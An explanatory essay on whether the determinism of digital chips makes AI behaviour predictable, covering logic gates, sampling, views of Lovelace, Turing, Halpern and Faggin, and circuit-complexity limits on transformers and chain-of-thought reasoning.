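# Does digital hardware limit how predictable AI behaviour is?

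## What do the hardware and the model each do, and what counts as predicting?

Modern AI systems run on digital chips, which store information as bits, each either 0 or 1, and process them with logic gates. A logic gate is a circuit element that turns one or more bits into one bit by a fixed rule. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Physically, a chatbot's reply is the result of a very large number of these steps. Some people infer from this that AI behaviour must be predictable, and others reply that numerical noise in the hardware makes it unpredictable. To judge either claim, we need to know what the chip does, what the trained model does, and what someone predicting a chatbot's behaviour would have to get right.

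### From gates to arithmetic

A truth table describes a gate completely, because it lists the output for every possible input. NOT flips its single input. OR outputs 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1. Engineers wire gates together to implement other rules. For example, XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when its two inputs, a and b, differ. Nand2Tetris' *Boolean Logic*, a chapter from a course on building a whole computer from one kind of gate, makes XOR from five simpler gates. Two NOT gates flip the inputs, one AND gate outputs 1 when a is 1 and b is 0, another outputs 1 when a is 0 and b is 1, and an OR gate combines the results. The logic doesn't depend on the material, and although most gates today are made of transistors etched in silicon, researchers have also built magnetic, optical and hydraulic ones.

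Arithmetic needs nothing beyond this. In binary, each place is worth twice the place to its right, so 1001 means 8 + 1, or 9. Adding two bits involves only four cases. Two 0s make 0, a 0 and a 1 in either order make 1, and two 1s make 2. In binary, 2 is written as 10, so the 0 stays in the column and the 1 carries to the next column on the left.

When two bits are added, the digit that stays in the column, called the sum, is 1 only when the bits differ, which is the XOR rule. The digit that moves to the next column, called the carry, is 1 only when both bits are 1, which is the AND rule, as Nisan and Schocken point out in *Boolean Arithmetic*. Two gates with the same inputs can therefore add two bits. Longer numbers need a circuit that adds three bits, since each column may also receive a carry from the column to its right. This circuit can be built from two of the two-bit adders and one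 extra gate. A row of these circuits, each passing its carry to the next, adds numbers of any length. For 1001 + 0101 (9 + 5), the rightmost column gives 0 and carries 1, and the other three columns each give 1, so the result is 1110 (14).

The circuit follows its rule even when the result is arithmetically wrong. When a four-bit adder adds 11 and 7, the true total is 18, or 10010 in binary, which has five bits. The adder keeps only the last four, 0010, so it gives 2 even though every gate has worked correctly.

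Multiplication uses the same parts. To multiply 1001 by 1010, AND gates produce a copy of 1001 for each 1 in the second number and a row of zeros for each 0, and adders total the shifted rows to get 1011010, which is 90. A circuit can also multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. This step is called a multiply-and-add, and it makes up most of the computation on AI chips.

These numbers are mostly fractions, and chips store them as floating-point numbers. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point, as in scientific notation, and the chip rounds after each operation. A format with three decimal digits would store 12,300 as 1.23 × 10⁴. Adding 4 would give 12,304, which rounds back to 12,300. The rounding also follows a fixed rule, although the total of a long sum can depend on the order in which the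 chip adds the terms.

### From arithmetic to the next word

The artificial neuron was originally similar to a logic gate. *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2020) traces it to a simplified model of the human neuron that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943. That model could be stated in propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT. Today's artificial neuron works on numbers rather than single bits. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and one more number (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total.

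The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example of a neuron with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding these to the bias gives 0.87. The sigmoid, a common choice of curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns 0.87 into about 0.70. This output becomes an input to other neurons. A network arranges large numbers of neurons in layers.

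Engineers specify the gates, the arithmetic and the layout of the network, but they do not choose the weights. The weights, a term that usually includes the biases, are the numbers inside a model that training sets and that stay fixed while people use it. During training, the model scores possible next words for a stretch of text, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the word that actually follows would score higher. The algorithm repeats this over an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, give examples of what a model can learn this way. A sentence about the square root of 4 contains some mathematics. Repeated sentences in which a professor is "he" may lead the model to associate professors only with men, even if no engineer intended it. A user's prompt changes only the text that the model works on and the intermediate numbers that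 result, not the weights.

Strictly, a language model works on tokens, each a word or piece of a word. One run of the model's arithmetic, from the input to a score for every possible next token, is a forward pass. The list of possible tokens is finite, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, shrink it to four so that the last step fits on a page. Their example is a customer-support agent whose input is "refund order please" and whose four candidate tokens are whole actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. (A real system would split such names into several tokens.)

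By the final layer, the toy model has condensed the input into two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. Each candidate has its own pair of weights. For "look up the order" these are 2.0 and 1.0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5, another multiply-and-add. The other three candidates score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

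| Candidate | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.637 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.202 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.142 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.019 |

The software still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, here "look up the order", and involves no random draw. Sampling lays the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. A number below 0.637 selects the lookup, while 0.70 falls in the next stretch and selects escalation. Before converting the scores to probabilities, the software divides them by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the lookup's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. Software usually treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding. The chosen token is added to the input for the next forward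 pass, so a different choice changes the input for every later token.

The "random" draw generally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same stream, so the draw involves no physical chance.

### Deterministic, repeatable, predictable

A process is deterministic when its present state and inputs fix its next state. It is repeatable when submitting the same input again gives bit-for-bit the same output. It is predictable when someone can forecast it correctly. Determinism doesn't guarantee predictability, as ordinary objects show, although people often assume it does.

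A deli's ticket dispenser is deterministic but not repeatable. Pressing the button twice gives 41 and then 42, because the machine always adds one to its stored number after each ticket.

A pocket calculator is repeatable, and it shows 51,759,911 every time someone enters 7,483 × 6,917. Most people couldn't predict all eight digits without doing the multiplication themselves, but they could say at once that the answer ends in 1 and is somewhere near 50 million. Someone who calls the output "predictable" could mean that people can predict all of it or only part of it.

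It is also possible to predict some features of a process that doesn't repeat exactly. Someone who tosses a coin a thousand times shouldn't expect to get the same sequence again, but the number of heads will almost always fall between 450 and 550.

A chatbot that samples its replies resembles the ticket dispenser. When a user sends the same message twice, the generator has moved along its stream between the two, and a different draw selects a different token. Hydari and Iqbal therefore object to treating "stochastic" as a synonym for "unrepeatable". They consider two copies of a model with the same weights, input and generator state, and assume that the forward pass is deterministic. The copies compute the same probabilities and their generators produce the same draw, so they select the same token. Their inputs and generator states still match after that, so the next token must match too,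 as must each one after it.

Hydari and Iqbal supply a script to check this. It runs two copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, on an ordinary processor, and each copy samples 40 tokens from the same seed. The two texts should be identical if the software versions match. This depends largely on the assumption about the forward pass, which requires fixed weights, tokens and numerical conditions on the chip. A commercial service that handles many users at once may not keep the numerical conditions fixed.

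### Five kinds of prediction

Forecasts of a chatbot differ in what they are forecasts of. Suppose that a shop uses one to answer customers who want refunds. At least five different questions could pass for "is it predictable?":

1. Replaying a run. The chatbot refused a customer's refund last Tuesday. If engineers restore everything as it was, will they get the same refusal, word for word?
2. Forecasting one output without running the model. A customer has just typed a complaint about a broken kettle. Can anyone say, before the model processes it, whether the chatbot will look up the order or escalate the case?
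3. Forecasting frequencies. Out of the next 10,000 complaints, how many will the chatbot escalate?
4. Guaranteeing a property over all inputs. Is there any message at all, however strange, that would get the chatbot to reveal another customer's address?
5. Forecasting a model not yet trained. The shop plans to switch to next year's model. Will that one be able to negotiate with a supplier, and will it invent discounts that don't exist?

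Engineers can replay a run without understanding the model, as long as they have good records. They need the weights, the full input, the seed and, if the chatbot consulted a live database, whatever the database returned that day. With these records they can reproduce the refusal exactly and still have no idea how the chatbot will respond to the next complaint. Replay is useful for finding out what went wrong after an accident, but it only works on runs that have already happened.

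Forecasting one output without running the model requires a shortcut. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it privately on the kettle complaint and, if the system is repeatable, announce the result before the customer sees it. As with the pocket calculator, they get the answer by running the computation. Sometimes a rough shortcut exists. For example, a chatbot addressed in English will probably answer in English, just as anyone can see that the product ends in 1.

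It can be possible to forecast how often an outcome will occur without being able to predict any single case. In the toy example, escalation has a probability of 0.202, so 10,000 independent draws on that same input should produce about 2,020 escalations, give or take 40, but nobody without the seed can predict which draws those will be. Real complaints vary, so the shop would have to estimate the rate from past conversations, and the forecast would hold only as long as new complaints resembled the old ones. Hydari and Iqbal recommend this sort of measurement for systems in use, covering success rates, types of failure, and the spread across runs.

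A guarantee over all inputs is much harder to establish, because a single exception defeats it. An XOR gate has only four possible inputs, so a test that tries all four is what Nand2Tetris calls "a complete empirical proof" that the design works. The same chapter warns that this isn't possible for more complex chips. A circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, but an engineer can reason that if each three-bit adder is right and the carries connect properly, every sum is right. For a chatbot with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are roughly 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of just 20 tokens, and real messages are much longer. Nobody will test them all, so any guarantee would have to come from reasoning about the weights or from restrictions placed around the model.

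A model that has not been trained yet cannot be run, and it has no past runs to replay or conversations to count, so a forecaster has to work from earlier models and the plans for the new one. A complete wiring diagram of the chip would add little, because next year's model may well run on the same chip as this year's and differ only in its layout and its weights, which training has not yet set.

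## How do people argue from deterministic hardware to predictable AI?

In its simplest form, the argument from hardware to predictable behaviour takes five lines:

1. Every logic gate gives a fixed output for given inputs.
2. A chip consists of gates and stored bits, so its present state and its inputs fix its next state.
3. An AI system's reply is the state that the chip reaches after a very large number of these steps.
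4. So the starting state and the inputs fix the reply.
5. So the reply is predictable.

The first four lines are about determinism, and they hold up well if the gates work as designed and the starting state includes the random number generator's seed. The problem is the last line, because people can't always predict a fixed result, as the pocket calculator example showed.

To get from a fixed reply to a correct forecast, we have to add a premise, and the premise depends on the kind of prediction:

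| Kind of prediction | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|
| Replaying a run | Records of the full starting state and every input |
| Forecasting one output without running the model | A shortcut that takes much less work than the run |
| Forecasting frequencies | Knowledge of which inputs people will send, and how often |
| Guaranteeing a property over all inputs | A proof that covers inputs nobody has tried |
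| Forecasting a model not yet trained | Knowledge of what training will produce |

Replay depends mostly on determinism and otherwise on good records. The other four kinds require some fact about the model or its users, which we can't learn just from knowing that every gate follows its rule. Forecasting frequencies doesn't even require determinism, as the example of the thousand coin tosses showed.

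### Lovelace and the orders we know how to give

One version of the argument is older than electronic computers. In the 1830s Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical digital computer that he never completed. Ada Lovelace, a mathematician who described the design, wrote in 1843 that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought its role was to help people use what they already knew.

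In *No Ghost in the Machine* (The American Scholar, spring 2020), Mark Halpern defends her view for modern computers. He finds two claims in her sentence: a computer does only what people know how to instruct it to do, and it can do everything they know how to instruct it to do. He uses the second claim to explain why computers keep achieving things that look like thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, for example, it analysed each position from scratch and relied on speed. On Halpern's account, programmers had found a good procedure and the machine carried it out. He extends the argument to the hardware by pointing out that software has to translate instructions, even those that look like ordinary language, into elementary operations on bits before the computer can execute them.

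Halpern rejects the belief that computers think and decide for themselves, but he doesn't conclude that people can forecast what computers will do. If a designer puts enough layers of processing between what a robot detects and what it does, he writes, "it may become impossible to foresee" how it will handle a particular situation. He says robots will do exactly what we have told them to do, which isn't necessarily what we want. In his view, if a military robot kills someone, its program caused the killing, even if the result horrifies the programmer. He therefore places any responsibility with the programmer or the commander, never with the robot.

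Robert Wilson, editor of The American Scholar, countered in *Autonomies* that programs now have too many layers for us to follow all the implications of our instructions, so we may have lost control of computers even if they do only what we tell them. He didn't think this made the dispute purely semantic. One reader, in a letter published in the magazine's *Responses to Our Spring 2020 Issue*, thought the real question was whether robots could be conscious. But Halpern and his critics agree that people can write instructions without foreseeing the consequences, which is the important fact for prediction.

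Machine learning makes it harder to say what "order" means. In Halpern's example of a program that learns to recognise cats, the programmer supplies thousands of pictures and a general goal, and training raises or lowers the weights according to how well the program does. Halpern accepts that nobody knows what such a program looks for. It might be a single pixel in the upper right corner that happened to be "on" in every cat picture. He expects researchers to work out what these programs are doing, and expects the programs to then seem like "just more software".

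Even if he is right about that, the engineers ordered the training procedure, not the pixel. If we say they ordered everything that follows from the procedure, including the pixel, then Lovelace's claim is true of any program and doesn't help us forecast what a program will do. If they ordered only what they had in mind, the pixel is a counterexample to her claim.

### Turing's replies to Lovelace

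Alan Turing gave several replies to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first agreed with Hartree, who had written in 1949 that her words didn't rule out a machine that could learn. Turing thought the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect one. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any other digital computer, so if any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could too.

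Halpern calls part of this "shabby". He thinks Turing knew that Lovelace meant the machine could do *only* what we order, and he points out that Turing includes "only" in a later paraphrase. This is a fair complaint about how Turing read her sentence, but Turing's other replies work even if she did mean "only".

Turing considered a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He attributed this to his own hurried calculations. He would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and then find that the experiment came out differently from what he had calculated.

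Halpern replies that surprise is a slippery notion. If a magician promises to make an elephant vanish, the audience is surprised when it vanishes, and even more surprised when the curtain opens and the elephant is still there. That is a good reason not to treat surprise as evidence that a machine thinks. Turing didn't claim that it was, and he expected critics to say that his surprises reflected no credit on the machine. His main target was the assumption that a mind learns all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact, a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. Someone with a chip's complete wiring diagram and a model's complete list of weights would still have to work out what follows from them.

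Turing's other reply was about teaching. He suggested that researchers build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, rather than program an adult mind directly. He saw that this might sound paradoxical, because if a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, it is unclear how learning can change them. He answered that the basic rules stay the same and learning changes lesser rules, which hold only for a time, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In a language model, the basic rules are roughly the training algorithm and the arithmetic of the forward pass, and learning changes the weights.

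Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, he thought, the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Because of this difference, he found it strange to say that a learning machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The teacher is in much the same position as a shop that estimates its chatbot's escalation rate from past conversations without knowing anything about the weights.

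### Turing's case for prediction

The same paper also contains a careful argument for predictability. Turing classed digital computers as discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. He admitted that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but for most purposes we can ignore them.

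His example was a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the three positions. A small table describes the whole machine:

| Position now | Next position, wheel free | Next position, lever stops wheel | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

Anyone who knows the starting position and when the lever will be used can work out every later position. If the wheel starts in position 1 and nobody touches the lever, it comes back to position 1 every three seconds. A million is one more than a multiple of three, so after a million seconds the wheel will be in position 2.

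Turing compared this to the French mathematician Laplace's view that someone who knew the position and velocity of every particle in the universe could predict its entire future. Turing thought his own kind of prediction was "rather nearer to practicability". In the universe as a whole, tiny errors can grow, so moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Turing held that this doesn't happen in discrete-state machines, and that even for real machines, reasonably accurate knowledge of the current state gives reasonably accurate knowledge of the state any number of steps later. That last claim needs separate checking for neural networks.

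The wheel has three states, but Turing put the number for the computer then running at Manchester at about 2^165,000, or roughly 10^50,000. To explain why such numbers are so large, he imagined a person calculating on 100 sheets of paper, each with room for 50 lines of 30 digits. The sheets hold 150,000 digits, so there are 10^150,000 ways to fill them. A table with a row for every state of the Manchester machine would be too long to write out, but a second digital computer can predict the machine without one, by applying the machine's rules to work out each state from the one before. Turing said that the second computer could mimic the first if it had enough storage and worked fast enough.

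For any sizeable machine, Turing's method of prediction is to run the same steps on another computer. People can use this to replay a run, or to get a result early if the second computer is faster or starts sooner, but they still have to run the steps. Turing's wheel can be predicted without doing so because its positions repeat every three seconds, but a discrete-state machine need not have such a simple pattern.

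Turing also described a program that shows how much predictability depends on what the forecaster can see. He was answering people who argue that humans can't be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. Turing replied that failing to find such rules doesn't prove there are none. If observation were bound to reveal them, then watching a discrete-state machine for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", should also teach us enough to predict it. But he had put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they hadn't tried.

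There are about 10^16 numbers of that length. Trying them all at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years, so an observer would have to find the rule from a tiny sample. Turing didn't prove that this was impossible, and he didn't report that anyone had taken up the challenge. But his logic is sound. Even though the program is deterministic and anyone with a copy can get any reply in advance by running it, a person who sees only the replies may be unable to predict any of them.

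Users of a commercial chatbot see only its replies, while the company that runs it has the weights. But users are better off than Turing's observer in one way, because a language model learns many of the regularities of human writing in training, whereas Turing presumably wrote his program so that its replies would show no useful pattern.

### Faggin's argument from copyable bits

The physicist Federico Faggin, who designed the first commercial microprocessor, the Intel 4004, argues from the kind of information that chips store. In his Bologna lecture *La natura della coscienza e del libero arbitrio*, Faggin (2023) describes a deterministic system as one in which an algorithm turns the present state into exactly one next state. He also distinguishes classical information, which can be copied, from quantum information, which can't. A computer's bits are classical. In a conversation printed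 in Corriere della Sera (2023), he said that classical information is well defined but can be cloned, and therefore cannot represent free will. Faggin uses this distinction in a theory of consciousness, but his claims about computers don't depend on that theory.

In the Thought Economics interview *Federico Faggin on Quantum Mechanics, AI & Consciousness*, Faggin calls the microprocessor "a wholly deterministic system" and says that an AI system's answer only *seems* unpredictable, because people can't follow the vast number of steps that lead to it. He compares this to a coin toss, where we don't know which side will land up but someone with all the information could determine it with certainty. In the Bologna lecture, he says more generally that probability in classical physics reflects our lack of knowledge.

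Being able to copy digital states strengthens the argument, because it explains how a forecaster could get the information. To predict a coin toss, someone would have to measure the coin's speed and spin, and every measurement has some error. But engineers can copy a chip's stored bits exactly, so they can start a second machine in the same state. They couldn't do this with an unknown quantum state, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying one exactly. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013), an essay on free will and prediction, discusses this theorem.

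Copying is therefore very useful for replaying a run and for running a model privately before a customer uses it, but much less useful for the other kinds of prediction.

Faggin also mistakenly says in the interview that a model's learned parameters are probabilistic and "aren't fixed". In an ordinary language model, the parameters stay fixed during use, and the probabilities belong to the possible next tokens. This mistake doesn't damage his case for determinism, since fixed parameters make that case simpler. His claim that people can trace every step "to see exactly why the computer produced a given output" is more doubtful. A full trace would show how each bit came to have its value, but it is much less clear whether anyone could learn from billions of such steps why a chatbot refused a refund.

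Faggin and Halpern both firmly defend the claim that computers follow fixed rules, but neither relies on the further claim that people can therefore predict what computers will do in practice. The chapter on machines in Faggin's *Irreducible* (2024) has a section called "Computers Are Deterministic", followed by one called "Computers Can Be Unpredictable". Halpern also accepts that designers may be unable to foresee what their systems will do.

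### The argument from noisy chips

One can also start from hardware and argue the opposite, that AI must be unpredictable. The argument is that chips are physical objects, and physical processes are noisy. Noise can change the result of a calculation, and a changed result can change the AI's reply.

"Noise" could mean, among other things, the quantum randomness that governs the electrons in every transistor. According to *The Birth of Quantum Computing* (2021), engineers have always tried to hide this randomness by using a large group of electrons to represent each 0 or 1, in the hope that a computer will give the same output each time. A few electrons can then behave differently without changing the bit. Faggin adds in his interview that engineers choose the voltage or magnetic thresholds that separate a 0 from a 1, and that computers work properly only within a narrow range of conditions.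 Too much heat, humidity or interference makes them fail.

Electrical noise sometimes causes a fault in digital hardware. Turing called this an "error of functioning" and distinguished it from an "error of conclusion", in which a machine works as designed but produces a false statement. A chatbot can tell a customer the wrong refund policy even when every gate works correctly, just as a four-bit adder with no faults can give 2 as the sum of 11 and 7. A false or surprising reply is therefore poor evidence that noise caused a fault.

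Varied replies are poor evidence too, because software often varies them on purpose. Turing described computers with a "random element", which follow instructions such as throwing a die and storing the result. He noted that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has one, since a machine that chose using the digits of pi would look much the same. The pseudo-random generators in today's chatbots have a similar effect. People sometimes also call floating-point rounding effects "numerical noise", although the rounding follows a fixed rule.

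Suppose, however, that noise does change some replies. Exact replay then becomes difficult or impossible, but it doesn't follow that the system is unpredictable in every sense. Turing discussed a similar case, the differential analyser, a calculating machine that was not of the discrete-state type. He said that a digital computer couldn't predict exactly what answers this machine would give, but that it could give "the right sort of answer". Asked for the value of pi, it might choose at random among five values:

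| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Turing thought an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell a differential analyser from a digital computer that chooses its values of π at random, with set probabilities. If the probabilities in his example match the analyser's own behaviour, noise prevents anyone from predicting the analyser's next answer, but 89% of its answers will be between 3.13 and 3.15 inclusive.

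## Do logic gates limit what a trained system can do?

The kind of logic gate a chip uses does not rule out any task, including conversation and mathematical proof, even though each gate only combines two bits by a fixed rule. The limits come from how many gates there are, how many of them a signal passes through in a row, how much memory the machine has, and how long it runs.

### One kind of gate is enough

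A NAND gate ("not and") outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. If both inputs receive the same bit, the gate flips it, so it acts as a NOT. A NAND followed by this NOT is an AND. Flipping both bits before they reach a NAND gives an OR, because the output is then 0 only when both original bits were 0. Engineers can therefore replace every AND, OR and NOT in a design with NANDs.

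AND, OR and NOT gates can implement any truth table. For each row whose output is 1, NOT gates flip the input bits that are 0 in that row, and an AND gate then outputs 1 for that row only. OR gates combine the results. XOR has two such rows, 01 and 10, so this method gives the five-gate design from Nand2Tetris. If no row outputs 1, the circuit only has to output a constant 0, as "a AND NOT a" does. A function with several output bits needs one such circuit for each bit. Logicians call NAND functionally complete because it can build every function from a finite number of bits to a finite number of bits.

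The recipe isn't always economical. For XOR, four NANDs are enough. The first combines a and b. The second combines a with the first gate's output, the third combines b with the first gate's output, and the fourth combines the results of the second and third:

| a | b | First | Second | Third | Fourth (a XOR b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
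| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A language model's input is finite too. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of the maximum length. For any table that pairs every possible input with a reply, some circuit of NAND gates would produce those replies, whether they were brilliant, malicious or nonsensical. The fact that a chip consists of gates therefore doesn't by itself rule out any reply.

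### Most functions need too many gates

That circuit might be too large to build. In 1949, Claude Shannon used a counting argument to show that most functions need enormous circuits. A truth table for n input bits has 2^n rows, and each row's output can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) functions with a one-bit output. For 20 input bits, that is 2^1,048,576 functions.

We can count the circuits in a similar way. In a circuit with s NAND gates, each of a gate's two inputs comes from one of the n input bits or one of the s gates. There are at most (n + s)² ways to connect each gate, and so at most (n + s)^(2s) ways to connect them all. With 20 input bits and 26,000 gates, this limit is about 2^763,000. There are far more functions than circuits, so almost every function of 20 bits needs more than 26,000 gates. In general, most functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates, and roughly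 that many are enough for any function of n bits.

For 100 bits, a little more than six tokens, 2^n/n is about 10^28. The largest AI chips have only a few times 10^12 transistors. A chip can do the work of a much larger circuit by reusing its gates billions of times a second, but its memory also limits what it can compute. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible weight settings, so a given design can compute at most that many functions. There are about 2^(1.3 × 10^30) yes-or-no functions of 100 bits, so training can reach only a tiny fraction of them.

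This limit is less serious than it sounds because almost all of those functions are patternless tables that nobody would want. Shannon's argument gives no example of a function that needs a huge circuit, and nobody has proved that any practical problem, such as scheduling, needs more than a small multiple of n gates.

A circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, also limits how many input bits an output can depend on. With two-input gates, an output can depend on at most two bits after one gate, four after two gates in a row, and 2^d after d gates. For an output to depend on a thousand bits, the circuit needs at least ten gates in a row, and each gate takes time to switch.

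### What a single forward pass can't do

Theorists have found a more specific limit for language models, which also comes from depth. Nearly all of these models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately. A longer prompt increases the amount of computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

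Complexity theorists sort problems by how a circuit has to grow as the input gets longer. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The circuits can use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes TC0 as including integer multiplication, division and sorting.

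In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, answering in a single forward pass, can solve only problems in TC0. Limited precision means that the number of bits in each stored value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Proofs of this kind replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the circuits need majority gates because attention has to average numbers from all input positions. If the precision doesn't grow with input length, the transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

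Suppose five cups stand in a row and each move in a long list rearranges them. Working out where every cup ends up is a task that might lie outside TC0. A person would follow the moves one at a time. A circuit can be quicker by merging each pair of neighbouring moves into one, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log n rounds for n moves.

This puts the cup problem in the class NC1. *LED* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, defines NC1 as the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows in proportion to log n and whose gates each have a limited number of inputs. The cup problem is one of the hardest in NC1, so if fixed-depth TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be equal.

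Most researchers believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody even knows whether TC0 contains all of P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that a single pass could not solve if TC0 and P differ, including finding exact solutions to systems of linear equations.

They also warn that the limit applies only to inputs that are long enough, and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when n is small. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated what input lengths a given number of layers can handle for problems like the cups, which can be solved by reading the input from left to right while keeping track of a fixed number of possible states. They showed that 32 layers, as in some small models, are enough for inputs of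 up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. These results show that suitable weights exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In the paper's experiments, however, the depth that trained models needed closely matched the theory.

### Writing out the steps

A chatbot rarely has to answer in one forward pass. It can first write intermediate tokens, usually called a chain of thought, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. For the cup problem, a model can write down the order of the cups after every move. Each step is then easy because it needs only the previous order and the next move.

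Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain depends on how many tokens the model can write. Together with later results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, their work gives this picture for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
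| About n | Every problem of the same type as the cups, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can solve |

The results in the more powerful rows come from mathematical constructions, many of which use an idealised form of attention or more numerical precision than real models have. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a construction closer to real models. It uses standard attention and rounded numbers, and the model's depth and width grow slowly with the length of the text. The paper finds that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format on AI chips, is precise enough for this construction up to about 10^38 tokens.

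They also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a search. The models failed beyond a certain length of text. Making them larger clearly helped, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, so the chip's number format wasn't what limited them, at least on this task. When the models could keep the text short by summarising their progress and continuing from the summary, small ones reliably solved very hard puzzles.

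He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested how much the written steps matter. They trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote out the running result were right at every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the steps before the model gave its answer, accuracy fell to chance (one in 60). Models trained without written steps did well on short lists of moves but failed once the list was too long for their number of layers.

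The same researchers erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the reasoning did. These results are harder to interpret because nobody knows how well a model could do on such problems in a single pass. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop is due to the limit on depth and how much to models having learned to rely on their written reasoning.

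Models can also fail at problems that are well within TC0, since training may not find a circuit of the right size and depth even when one exists. For example, transformers struggle to learn parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s) for long strings unless they write out steps. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a simplified model of attention, the number of steps for parity has to grow in proportion to the length of the string. In their experiments, ordinary transformers trained on strings of up to 500 bits could skip some steps but needed at least about one in three.

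### How chips influence which models get built

The limit on a single forward pass comes from the design of transformers, which suits the chips they run on. During training, the whole text is available, so a chip can process every position at the same time. An older type of model, the recurrent network, reads one token after another and updates a stored state each time. It can follow the cups because its chain of steps grows with the input. But each step has to wait for the one before, so most of the thousands of arithmetic units on a parallel chip would sit idle.

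Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this is a general trade-off, and that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will probably have similar limits. They describe this as speculation. They add that the limits might help a model learn by narrowing down what it has to search through, although they have no evidence for that.

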